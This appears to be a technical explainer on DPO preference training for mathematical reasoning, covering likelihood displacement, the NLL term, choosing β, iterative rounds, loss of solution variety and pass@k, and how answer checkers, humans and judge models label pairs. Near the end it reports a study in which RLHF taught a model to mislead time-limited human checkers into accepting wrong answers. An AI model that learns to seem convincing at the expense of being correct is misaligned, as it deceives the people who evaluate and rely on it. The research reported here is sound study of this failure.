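When the chosen trace becomes less probable, other responses become more probable, and the harm depends on which ones. Razin and colleagues trained models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the words that became more probable included "yes" in lower case. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. They call the first kind of shift benign and the second catastrophic.

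They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and pairs of the same type tended to have the highest scores. The closest equivalent in mathematics is a pair of two right answers, which an answer checker creates when it wrongly rejects one of them. Such pairs may therefore harm the model rather than just teach it nothing.

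A mathematics problem has many correct solutions that differ only in wording, so when training makes a chosen trace less likely, the lost probability can go to equally good solutions. But far more possible responses are wrong than right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason such displacement can hurt performance in mathematics, where several groups had found that DPO lowered accuracy. A developer can check where the probability went by sampling new traces for the training problems. If the chosen traces have become less likely but the pass rate has risen, the probability went to other correct solutions.

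### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed a loss called DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen trace falls below its starting probability. With r_w and r_l for the two log-ratios, it replaces the DPO margin with

$$\beta\bigl(r_w - r_l - \lambda\max(0,\,-r_w)\bigr)$$

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that λ was set to values from 5 to 500. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, log-ratios of +2 and −3 still give a margin of 0.5, because the penalty is zero. For log-ratios of −5 and −10, the penalty lowers the margin to −2 and raises the loss from 0.47 to 2.13.

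The penalty doesn't remove the incentive to push the rejected trace down. If the chosen trace stays at −5, training can bring the margin back to 0.5 by lowering the rejected one to −35. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly finds that rejected responses still heavily influence DPO-Positive, which can make a model more likely to produce responses unlike either one in the pair.

### The founding experiment

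Pang and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen trace to the DPO loss. They started from Llama-2-70B-chat and the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by "Final answer:". From 30 traces per problem, plus the dataset's human solution, they formed ten pairs per problem, which left 55,000 to 60,000 after filtering. The loss for each pair was

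$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

where |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen trace. The added part is the NLL term, short for negative log-likelihood, and α is its weight. The term gets smaller as the chosen trace becomes more probable, whatever happens to the rejected one.

They compared this loss with plain DPO on the same pairs and with fine-tuning on the chosen traces alone, then repeated the comparison on MATH and ARC. For MATH they sampled 20 traces per problem and took 15 pairs, which gave about 75,000 pairs in total. The MATH prompt included four worked examples to show the answer format. For ARC they took 20 pairs per question and had no human reasoning to add.

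| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen traces | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuning on chosen traces, then plain DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the NLL term, one round | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| DPO with the NLL term, final round | 81.6% | 20.8% | 86.7% |

The final round was the fourth for GSM8K and the third for the other two benchmarks. On GSM8K, plain DPO improved the model, but less than fine-tuning on the chosen traces did. On MATH, plain DPO didn't help, and running it after fine-tuning erased the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning first did not make up for leaving out the NLL term, and it made no difference to the full method, which reached 73.1% on GSM8K either way.

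The probability curves fit this explanation. Under plain DPO on GSM8K, the chosen traces became less likely, especially when the model had already been fine-tuned on them. With the NLL term, they became more likely. The margin between chosen and rejected traces grew in every run, so it did not reveal this drop. On ARC, the chosen traces became only slightly more likely under plain DPO, which scored within two points of the full method. This is only a correlation across three datasets. Pang and colleagues also tuned α and β while training with the combined loss, which may have put plain DPO at a disadvantage.

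The benefit of the rejected traces varied just as much. The combined loss beat fine-tuning on the chosen traces alone by 7.9 points on GSM8K but by only 0.9 on MATH.

The model and the benchmarks are old. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and started at 12.5% on MATH, while the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model in an earlier section scored 91.2% before any preference training. Llama 2 therefore had room for improvements that current models have already made.

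A later comparison makes the NLL term look less essential. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on pairs of its own GSM8K solutions with 20 versions of DPO, five runs each. The versions included DPO-Positive and two losses, CPO and ORPO, that add fine-tuning on the chosen response but use no reference model. None beat plain DPO by a statistically significant amount after a correction for the number of comparisons. However, ORPO scored 53.9%, 4.1 points above plain DPO, and five runs are too few to rule out a real difference of that size.

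Li found that plain DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy from 75.8% to 83.9%, while fine-tuning on the dataset's solutions raised it to 76.4%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning did better than DPO, reaching 54.4% compared with 49.1%. At this size, five methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by 0.54 points on MATH, and Li attributes much of the GSM8K spread to answer format. A large GSM8K gap between two training losses is therefore weak evidence about their effect on reasoning.

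### The weight of the NLL term

α sets how strongly the NLL term raises the likelihood of the chosen trace, relative to the DPO term. The DPO term does so with weight βσ(−m), where m is the margin, and the NLL term with weight α/|y_w|. With β = 0.1, α = 1 and a 100-token trace, the DPO weight is 0.05 before the first update and the NLL weight is 0.01. By a margin of 3, the DPO weight has shrunk to about 0.005, half the NLL weight.

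In the earlier example with the longer rejected gradient, the chosen trace would therefore lose probability until the margin reached about 0.9, then start to recover. An α of 2 would prevent this initial fall. For a 1,000-token trace with α = 1, recovery would begin only at a margin of about 3.5. Margins can grow faster for long traces, since each log-ratio sums over more tokens, but the same α may not work when a developer moves from short word problems to long reasoning.

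Dividing by length keeps the term small and prevents long solutions from dominating it. Without the division, α = 1 would give the term a weight of 1, twenty times the initial DPO weight, and training would be little more than imitation.

Pang and colleagues tried α at 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose 1. The best value depends on the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, mixed fine-tuning into DPO in different proportions for a Llama 3.2 and a Phi-3 model, and found no fixed proportion that suited both on GSM8K and MATH. A reward model scored their pairs, so the proportions may not carry over to pairs labelled by checking answers. The term may also matter less when the traces are fresher, since it did not help in online training.

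A model can get worse at some tasks even when training keeps the chosen traces likely. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on financial filings with a length-normalised DPO loss and a fine-tuning term of weight 0.5. The chosen responses kept roughly their original probability, and more than 96% of the margin came from the rejected ones becoming less likely. Accuracy barely changed on extracting details from a filing, but dropped 3.5 points on writing tool calls and 30 points on sorting queries into five categories. The sorting task required a bare label, while most of the chosen responses were long analyses. Yuan ran no comparison without the fine-tuning term, so we can't tell how much damage it prevented. Razin and colleagues found that a fine-tuning term prevented the drop in refusals, but that keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest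 similarity scores raised refusals further.

### What the rejected traces contribute

Fine-tuning on correct traces also makes wrong ones more probable. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only the chosen GSM8K traces, the probability of the rejected traces rose almost as much as that of the chosen ones. The two kinds of trace share their vocabulary, layout and most of their arithmetic, so separating their probabilities requires a loss that includes the rejected trace.

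In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects in online reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems, using only the model's correct traces in one run and only its incorrect ones in another. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

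| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right traces only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong traces only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right traces at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Penalising wrong traces alone achieved most of GRPO's improvement in single-attempt accuracy on MATH, and it preserved the model's original ability to find a correct answer in many attempts. The AIME differences at 256 attempts amount to a few problems out of 30. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on wrong traces alone matched standard training on problems similar to the training set.

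A model can improve without training on a correct trace because the probability removed from a wrong token goes to the alternatives that were already likely. Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.5, the right one 0.4 and a third 0.1. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, a penalty changes their scores in the proportions −0.25, +0.20 and +0.05, so the right token gains most. If the model had given the penalised token 0.99, as it might for the end of a common word, the change would be only −0.0099. Penalising a wrong trace therefore does little damage to the ordinary language in it.

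This works only if the model already tends towards the right answer when it isn't making the mistake. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong in mathematics. Performance also began to fall after hundreds of updates when they trained on wrong traces alone, but not when they included right traces at a tenth of the weight.

Offline DPO has less protection than online training against lowering the probability of rejected traces too far. In online training, once the model stops making a mistake, the mistake no longer appears in the samples and is no longer penalized. An offline pair stays in the dataset, so DPO keeps lowering the probability of its rejected trace until the margin is large, even if the model stopped writing anything like it long ago. This is another reason to include a loss term for the chosen trace.

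*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, because these teach more than random errors. But these solutions also resemble correct ones, so pairs that include them may be the most prone to displacement. This is a reason to include the NLL term when training on them, although none of these experiments tested the combination directly.

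Wrong traces also contain much useful reasoning. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models to imitate traces from Qwen3-8B. Models that imitated its wrong mathematics traces improved less at mathematics than models that imitated its right ones, but improved more at reasoning in other subjects. Because the wrong traces came from a capable model, they presumably included many sound steps, which whole-trace DPO would have penalised.

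### Choosing β

The constant β determines how wide the gap between the two log-ratios must be before a pair loses most of its influence. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) describes β as the sharpness of a soft threshold. A pair's weight σ(−m) falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the gap reaches 44 at β = 0.05, 22 at β = 0.1, 4.4 at β = 0.5 and 2.2 at β = 1. A small β therefore leaves more room for the chosen trace to become less likely as the gap widens.

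A larger β can also mean larger updates at the same learning rate, because the initial push on each trace is β/2. It also reduces the relative weight of the NLL term, which doesn't contain β. For a 100-token trace with α = 1, the NLL term adds 20% to the initial upward push at β = 0.1 but only 2% at β = 1, so it makes sense to search for α and β together. Pang and colleagues tried β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and chose 0.1 for GSM8K.

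Accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with β. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three 7-billion-parameter models at many values of β. Mistral-7B preferred the right answers on a set of logic questions only in a narrow band around β = 0.01, while Qwen-1.5-7B changed smoothly. Training at a high β also caused losses in capability that remained after β was lowered, so a developer who finds that β was too high should restart from the original model.

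### Curves to watch

The loss and the preference margin can improve while the model gets worse. For LLaMA-2-7B, Pollanen found a correlation of −0.91 between the margin and performance on the logic questions, so choosing the model with the largest margin would have picked one of the worst. It is better to plot the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected traces separately, for both training and held-out pairs.

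| Chosen traces | Rejected traces | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Fall | Training works as intended | Continue while held-out accuracy rises |
| Rise | Rise | Imitation dominates | Lower α |
| Stay flat | Fall steeply | The margin comes from suppression | Test other tasks and stop earlier |
| Fall | Fall faster | Likelihood displacement | Measure the pass rate, then raise α or remove the most similar pairs |

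The average can look fine even when a minority of chosen traces have become much less likely, so it helps to plot a histogram of their log-ratios too. A brief dip early in training is not a problem if the curve recovers, as the calculation with α suggests it can.

Accuracy on held-out problems should determine when training stops. Pang and colleagues chose their stopping point this way, then trained again for the same number of updates with the held-out problems included. Errors in the answer checker can also distort this accuracy. Partway through one of Yuan's experiments, accuracy on the extraction task was 61.6% under strict string matching, but 98.8% when the checker treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer. A sudden drop in accuracy is a reason to read some of the failed answers before changing the loss.

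## Repeating the round: fresh samples, shrinking gains and lost variety

Every preference pair contains a mistake made by the model that wrote it, but training changes which mistakes the model makes. Suppose a model often stops one step early on the clips problem. After several hundred updates it rarely does, but it now sometimes doubles the April figure instead of halving it. Training on the old pairs still penalises stopping early, but few of those pairs contain the new mistake. To catch it, the developer has to sample from the changed model, check the answers and build new pairs.

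### From offline to online

Training methods differ in s, the number of updates between resamplings. Offline training samples once, so s is infinite. In iterative training, s is the length of a round, often a full pass over the problems. Online training resamples before every update, so s is 1. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) call training between the offline and online extremes "semi-online". Each of their updates on mathematics used 64 problems, so at s = 100 the model trained on up to 6,400 problems before the next resampling. That is nearly a full pass over GSM8K's training set, so this setting resembles iterative training with one pair per problem.

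A larger s makes sampling easier to organise. The traces for the next s batches don't depend on the updates in progress, so separate processors can generate them all in parallel. At s = 1, sampling and training have to alternate.

To compare these settings, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a large collection of competition problems. They removed proofs because an answer checker can't judge them, multiple-choice questions because they encourage guessing, and synthetic problems because their reference answers may be wrong. About 261,000 problems remained. For DPO, they paired one random right trace with one random wrong one.

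| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO, s = 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Resampling added 3.5 to 5.2 points to the offline result on MATH-500 and 2.4 to 3.2 on the NuminaMath test. Resampling more or less often made no clear difference. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points on MATH-500 and about half a point on NuminaMath. They reflect variation across repeated samples from each trained model, but not across repeated training runs.

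Fresh traces may not explain the whole gap, because Lanchantin and colleagues also updated the reference model along with the sampler in the semi-online and online DPO runs, but kept the original one in the offline run. The choice of reference model can make a large difference. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces an online loss that compares traces within a group. Training with this loss gave an average of 46.58% on five mathematics benchmarks when the reference model was replaced every 160 updates, but only 32.96% when it stayed fixed.

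They also show what updating the reference model does in theory. If each of T rounds fully reached its best solution, the final model would be

$$\pi_T(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_0 is the initial model. Four rounds at β = 0.1 therefore have the same target as one round at β = 0.025. DPO shares this target, so every update of the reference model lets training move further from where it began.

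### Length collapse and other tests

When Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed during online DPO, the traces became extremely short and accuracy on held-out problems fell. Early in training, the model's shorter traces were correct more often than its longer ones, so DPO could train the model to favour short traces rather than correct ones. This is more dangerous in online training because the updated model generates the next traces. Faster training also increased the risk. In stable runs, the traces gradually lengthened.

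Adding the NLL term with a weight of 1 didn't help in online or semi-online training. The chosen traces were not losing much probability, so the term had little to correct. Averaging the loss over all the right–wrong pairs in a group gave about the same accuracy on held-out problems as using one random pair per problem.

### DPO and GRPO on the same eight traces

Suppose two of eight traces for a problem are right. GRPO gives each right trace a reward of 1 and each wrong trace a reward of 0. To calculate a trace's advantage, it subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from the trace's reward and, in its original form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives this deviation as √(c(N − c))/N for c right traces out of N, which is about 0.43 here.

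| | GRPO | DPO with one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Two right traces | Raises both, with an advantage of +1.73 each | Raises one, ignores the other |
| Six wrong traces | Lowers all six, with an advantage of −0.58 each | Lowers one, ignores five |
| Strength of the update | Depends on how many traces in the group are right | Depends on the margin between the two traces |
| All eight right or all wrong | Every advantage is 0 | No pair exists |

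Lanchantin and colleagues left out the division, so their advantages were +0.75 and −0.25. They skipped roughly half of the NuminaMath problems in each batch because the traces for each of those problems were either all correct or all incorrect.

The two methods are closer than the table suggests. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, without the limits GRPO places on the size of each update, its update for a group is

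$$\frac{\sqrt{c(N-c)}}{N}\,\bigl(\bar{s}_w - \bar{s}_l\bigr)$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average log-probability gradients of the right and the wrong traces. Their difference is the same as the average over all 12 possible pairs of the right trace's gradient minus the wrong one's. DPO moves the model along the same differences, with other weights.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) nonetheless concludes that GRPO and DPO are not equivalent, because in GRPO the weight of a pair depends on the rest of the group. The advantages of a right and a wrong trace differ by 2 in a group of two, but by 2.31 in the group of eight. This conclusion is about the weights of the updates, so it is compatible with the earlier result about their directions. The weights also determine which problems count most. By the formula, a group of eight has a weight of 0.33 with one right trace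 and 0.5 with four. DPO gives every new pair the same starting weight if the reference model is up to date.

The number of traces GRPO needs per group is less clear. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study called "It Takes Two", in which groups of two matched or beat groups of sixteen on most reasoning benchmarks. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, groups of four scored 55.7% on MATH-500, groups of eight 58.1% and groups of twelve 57.6%. Small groups save fewer traces than their size suggests, because their traces are more often all correct or all wrong, which makes the group unusable. At a pass rate of 0.1, groups of two need about 11 traces for each usable group, compared with 20 for groups of sixteen.

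### How old the traces can be

Sampling at every update was also unnecessary in other experiments, provided the loss suited older traces. *Humanline* (2025) modified GRPO to allow sampling up to 64 times less often. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 59.3% on MATH-500, the same as with online GRPO. When Zhang and Zhang raised the number of updates per sampling from 8 to 128, accuracy fell with ordinary GRPO but not with their own loss. DPO may have worked so well at s = 100 because it makes no assumption about which model wrote a pair.

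A single round of sampling can be enough to improve some models. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight traces for each MATH training problem and never resampled. Offline DPO raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.8% to 47.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 43.6% to 45.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but left Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at about 29.7%. Adding the NLL term lowered the Qwen3-4B-Base result to 45.3% and barely changed the other two.

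The paper's own method, FPA, uses no pairs. It raises the probability of right traces and lowers that of wrong ones, weighting each trace by the probability the model is likely to give it later in training. It predicts that probability by extrapolating the change in token scores since the start. A wrong trace whose probability is already falling therefore loses weight early, before lowering it further also suppresses steps that right traces need. FPA averaged 51.8%, 49.4% and 30.9% on the three models. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it reached 73% on MATH-500 in about 3 hours, including sampling, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, took about 17 hours on the same hardware. So part of offline DPO's weakness comes from its loss and not from the age of the traces.

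### Why later rounds gain less

Gains shrink over successive rounds. Pang and colleagues gained 17.5 points on GSM8K in the first round and 8.5 in the next three combined. In the PACE experiments, the N = 16 run lost accuracy by its fourth round. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models iteratively on mathematics, code and common-sense questions, and accuracy usually levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds.

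*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) attributes the shrinking gains partly to a shortage of suitable problems. A pair needs both a right and a wrong trace, but after each round the model gets more problems right in every sample, and it still never solves the hardest ones. An imperfect answer checker makes the shortage worse, because its mistakes produce a growing share of the remaining pairs. When the researchers split NuminaMath into five parts and used a new part in each round, accuracy kept rising.

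The starting model also affects which kind of round works best. Wu and colleagues compared DPO, fine-tuning on correct traces, and alternating the two. A method that included DPO did best when more than half of the initial model's sampled answers were correct. Otherwise, fine-tuning alone usually did best. This pattern held in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset; the exception was Mistral-7B on MATH.

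Too much training within one round can limit improvement in later rounds. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model 200 times on one small batch before giving it the rest of the mathematics data. It never caught up in mathematics with a model that had trained on each batch once. To undo part of the overfitting, they periodically average the model's current parameters with its initial ones.

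### How repetition narrows the range of solutions

Repeated training also makes a model's solutions more alike. A common measure of variety is the entropy of the next token, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 88% and 12%, the entropy is 0.37. At 99% and 1%, it is 0.06. Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply in all their online and semi-online runs on mathematics, with both DPO and GRPO. It did not fall in the offline run, but they measured that run's entropy on traces generated before training, so they could have missed a drop. They also tried a bonus for high entropy at four strengths, but it did not reliably keep entropy stable.

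Part of this decline is harmless, because a model that makes fewer kinds of mistakes writes fewer kinds of solutions. In theory, training should not change the mix of correct solutions. The target formula multiplies the probability of every correct trace for a problem by the same factor, so a model that uses two valid methods in a ratio of 3 to 1 would keep that ratio.

In practice, training uses a limited number of samples. A method that appears in 1% of the model's traces is missing from 92% of groups of eight, so most updates raise the probability of only the common methods. The rare method is then even less likely to appear in the next round.

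Wu and colleagues confirmed that variety also falls among correct solutions. After every round, they sampled 50 traces per problem and measured how much they varied in wording, meaning and equations, separately for correct and incorrect traces. All three kinds of variety declined in both groups.

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tried to prevent this loss of variety over six rounds of DPO with an NLL term on Mistral-7B. They kept the traces from all earlier rounds, removed outliers, and picked traces that differed as much as possible from those already selected. This raised their measures of variety by 10% to 45% without lowering single-attempt accuracy, but it did not consistently help the model solve more problems when it had 50 attempts. When each round sampled 10 traces per problem, the model solved 61.0% of MATH problems, compared with 58.0% for ordinary iterative training. When each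 round sampled 50, it solved 58.6%, compared with 60.6%. On GSM8K the share solved barely changed.

### What many attempts show

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k traces is right. For a problem with pass rate p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A problem with a pass rate of 0.05 contributes 5% to pass@1 but 96% to pass@64, so pass@k at large k depends mostly on the hardest problems.

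*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that models trained by online reinforcement learning beat their base models with few attempts per problem but fell behind with many. Later studies found the same pattern. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it to problems that the base model rarely solves. Correct traces for these problems seldom appear in a training group, and GRPO gradually loses them. A variant designed to preserve these traces improved both pass@1 and accuracy over many attempts.

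*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. That drop is weak evidence, since it would equal one problem on a 30-problem test.

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often on every problem. One solves 70% of the problems and the other solves the remaining 30%, so pass@1 is 50%. If training makes the model use the more successful method 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 69.6%. But the pass rate on the remaining 30% drops to 1%, and pass@64 across all problems falls from almost 100% to 84%.

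The proof holds only if each method is the only one that solves some of the problems and the model uses the same mix of methods on every problem. A model that learns which method suits which problem can improve without this loss. Liu also proves that if each problem has its own policy and the updates are exact, accuracy does not fall on any problem.

Pass@k has its own weakness, because a model given enough attempts will get some answers right by luck. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing solves 64% of problems in 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting only problems that a model solves with a chosen level of reliability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* counts only right answers with sound reasoning. The trained model stayed ahead of its base model by that measure, most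 clearly on AIME 2025, a competition held after the base model's training data ended.

For preference pairs, the evidence mostly suggests that later rounds make existing abilities more reliable. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, accuracy with 50 attempts stayed flat from round to round, while single-attempt accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points on GSM8K and 2 to 4 on MATH. Wu and colleagues gave the initial model up to 64 attempts at the problems that only a later model had solved under greedy decoding, and it solved nearly all of them. This result is informative for mathematics but much less so for CommonsenseQA, where 64 guesses among five options would almost always include the right one.

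Wu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on GSM8K and tested it on less familiar algebra problems from MATH. Iterative DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They conclude that the model improved on simple problems at the expense of hard ones, but a wider relative gap alone doesn't establish this. If accuracy rose from 50% to 60% on the easiest level and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the relative gap would widen even though both had improved.

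### When to stop

The number of usable pairs is the earliest sign, because the developer knows it before training on the round begins. Rao and colleagues expect SAI-DPO to end when few trainable problems remain. If most pairs are missing because the model produced no correct trace, another round on the same problems will probably add little.

Held-out accuracy needs enough data to show a small gain. With one attempt at each of 1,000 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, so an apparent one-point gain could be noise. Several traces per problem reduce the error and also provide an estimate of pass@k. If c of n traces for a problem are right, the estimate is

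$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the share of all possible sets of k traces that contain no right one. If accuracy has been flat for two rounds, it is sensible to stop and keep the earlier model, which has usually lost less variety.

Falling entropy is a reason to check pass@k before deciding whether to stop. If pass@k holds steady, the model may only be making fewer mistakes, but if pass@k falls too, the model is losing solutions. A sudden drop in average trace length is more urgent, and the developer should return to a model saved before the drop began.

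How much the lost variety matters depends partly on how the model is used. A developer who needs only one answer per question may accept a lower pass@64 in exchange for a higher pass@1, but one who samples many answers and uses a verifier to pick one can't. Another round of training also depends on variety. Pass@N on the training problems is the chance that at least one of N traces is right, so when it falls, fewer hard problems can supply a chosen trace.

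## Compared with human preferences and judge models

Each new round needs labels for thousands of fresh traces. The answer checker can label them with very little compute, but it checks only the final answer. A developer could instead ask people which of two traces they prefer, have a judge model or reward model score both, or favour the trace whose answer is most common among the model's own samples. DPO can train on pairs from any of these sources, but they can label the same two traces in opposite ways.

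### A clear wrong solution and a clumsy right one

Take the longer problem about Natalia. She sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, at 2 dollars each, spends a quarter of the money on materials and divides the rest equally among three friends. How much does each friend get? Suppose a model writes these two traces:

> The number of clips sold is 48 + 24 = 72. The sales brought in 72 × 2 = 144 dollars, which leaves 144 − 36 = 108 dollars after materials. Natalia and her three friends make four people, so each friend gets 108 / 4 = 27 dollars.

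> 96 dollars for April plus 48 for May is 144. Three quarters of it is left for three friends to share, so each gets one quarter, and 144 / 4 is 36 dollars.

The first trace is tidy but wrongly counts Natalia among the people who share the money, while the second is correct but hard to follow. The answer checker selects the second because only its final answer matches the reference answer, 36. A person who works through the problem will do the same, but one who skims may prefer the first because it sets out every step.

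A judge model's choice depends on which qualities it scores and how much each one counts. Suppose it gives the first trace 0 for correctness, 0.9 for efficiency and 0.9 for coherence, and the second trace 1, 0.3 and 0.4. If all three count equally, the wrong trace scores higher, 0.60 to 0.57. If correctness counts for half of the total and the others for a quarter each, the right trace scores higher, 0.68 to 0.45.

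A label based on a vote among the model's samples also depends on traces outside the pair. If 9 of 16 traces answer 36 and 5 answer 27, the vote selects the clumsy trace, which answers 36. It would select the tidy trace, which answers 27, if those counts were reversed.

| Source of the label | What it measures | Cost | Tasks | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Match with the reference answer | Very low | Short known answers, code with tests | Fails right answers in unexpected forms |
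| Human annotator | A person's view of the whole response | Minutes per trace | Anything a person can assess | Passes convincing mistakes |
| Judge or reward model | Estimated quality | One model call per trace or pair | Almost any text | Usually passes too much |
| Agreement among samples | How common the answer is | No labelling beyond the sampling | Answers a program can group | Favours the model's common mistakes |

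The first row describes mathematics. Code tests more often err in the other direction, because wrong programs can pass when there are too few tests. Gupta and Joshi report that one research team gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' pass rates by up to 19% to 29%.

### What human labels cost and miss

People can assess qualities that can't be judged from the final answer, such as whether an explanation would help the person who asked for it, but they need time to read each trace. Pang and colleagues sampled 30 traces for each of about 7,500 GSM8K problems. At two minutes per trace, a person would need 7,500 hours to label all 225,000. Comparing only one pair per problem would take about 500 hours, and many of those pairs would contain two right or two wrong traces.

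Human annotators also disagree with one another. The developers of InstructGPT, an early chat model trained on human preferences, reported in 2022 that their annotators agreed about 73% of the time. If each annotator departed from a shared preference independently and at the same rate, that rate would be about 16%. The comparisons covered general requests, where taste plays a part, so people may agree more often about mathematics.

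Labelling individual steps is even harder. PRM800K is a large dataset in which people marked the steps of solutions to MATH problems as correct or not. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of its labels are wrong. If those errors were independent, only about a third of five-step solutions would have a correct label on every step.

Experts with enough time can still find faults that models overlook. In Rao and colleagues' test of lucky traces, mathematics PhDs found two to four times as many faulty traces as the two judge models did.

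The most serious weakness of human labels is that they can train a model to be convincing instead of correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to check a model's answers before and after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming tasks, although the model had not become better at either. Human-labelled preference pairs create the same incentive. If annotators often prefer tidy mistakes like the first trace above, DPO will make such mistakes more likely.

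### A checker and a judge on the same outputs

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of a rule-based checker and a judge model on 500 MATH-500 outputs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Judge model | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

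In one false rejection, the checker marked a probability of 0.028672 wrong because the reference answer was the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. In one false acceptance, the model was asked to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. It copied the problem incorrectly and then wrote one empty answer box after another, which the judge accepted.

The percentages are shares of all 500 outputs, so they understate the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. Cai and colleagues measured the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500 at about 52%. If half of the 500 outputs were right, the judge accepted about 68% of the right ones and 67% of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The checker would have accepted 79% of the right ones and none of the wrong ones.

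However, the judge was weak, and was almost certainly TinyV, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that serves as the judge in the rest of the paper. Xu and colleagues built TinyV to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had already marked wrong. Here it received the problem and the model's solution, and judged the solution without that first check. The result is weak evidence about how well a large judge model would do, especially one that also receives the reference answer.

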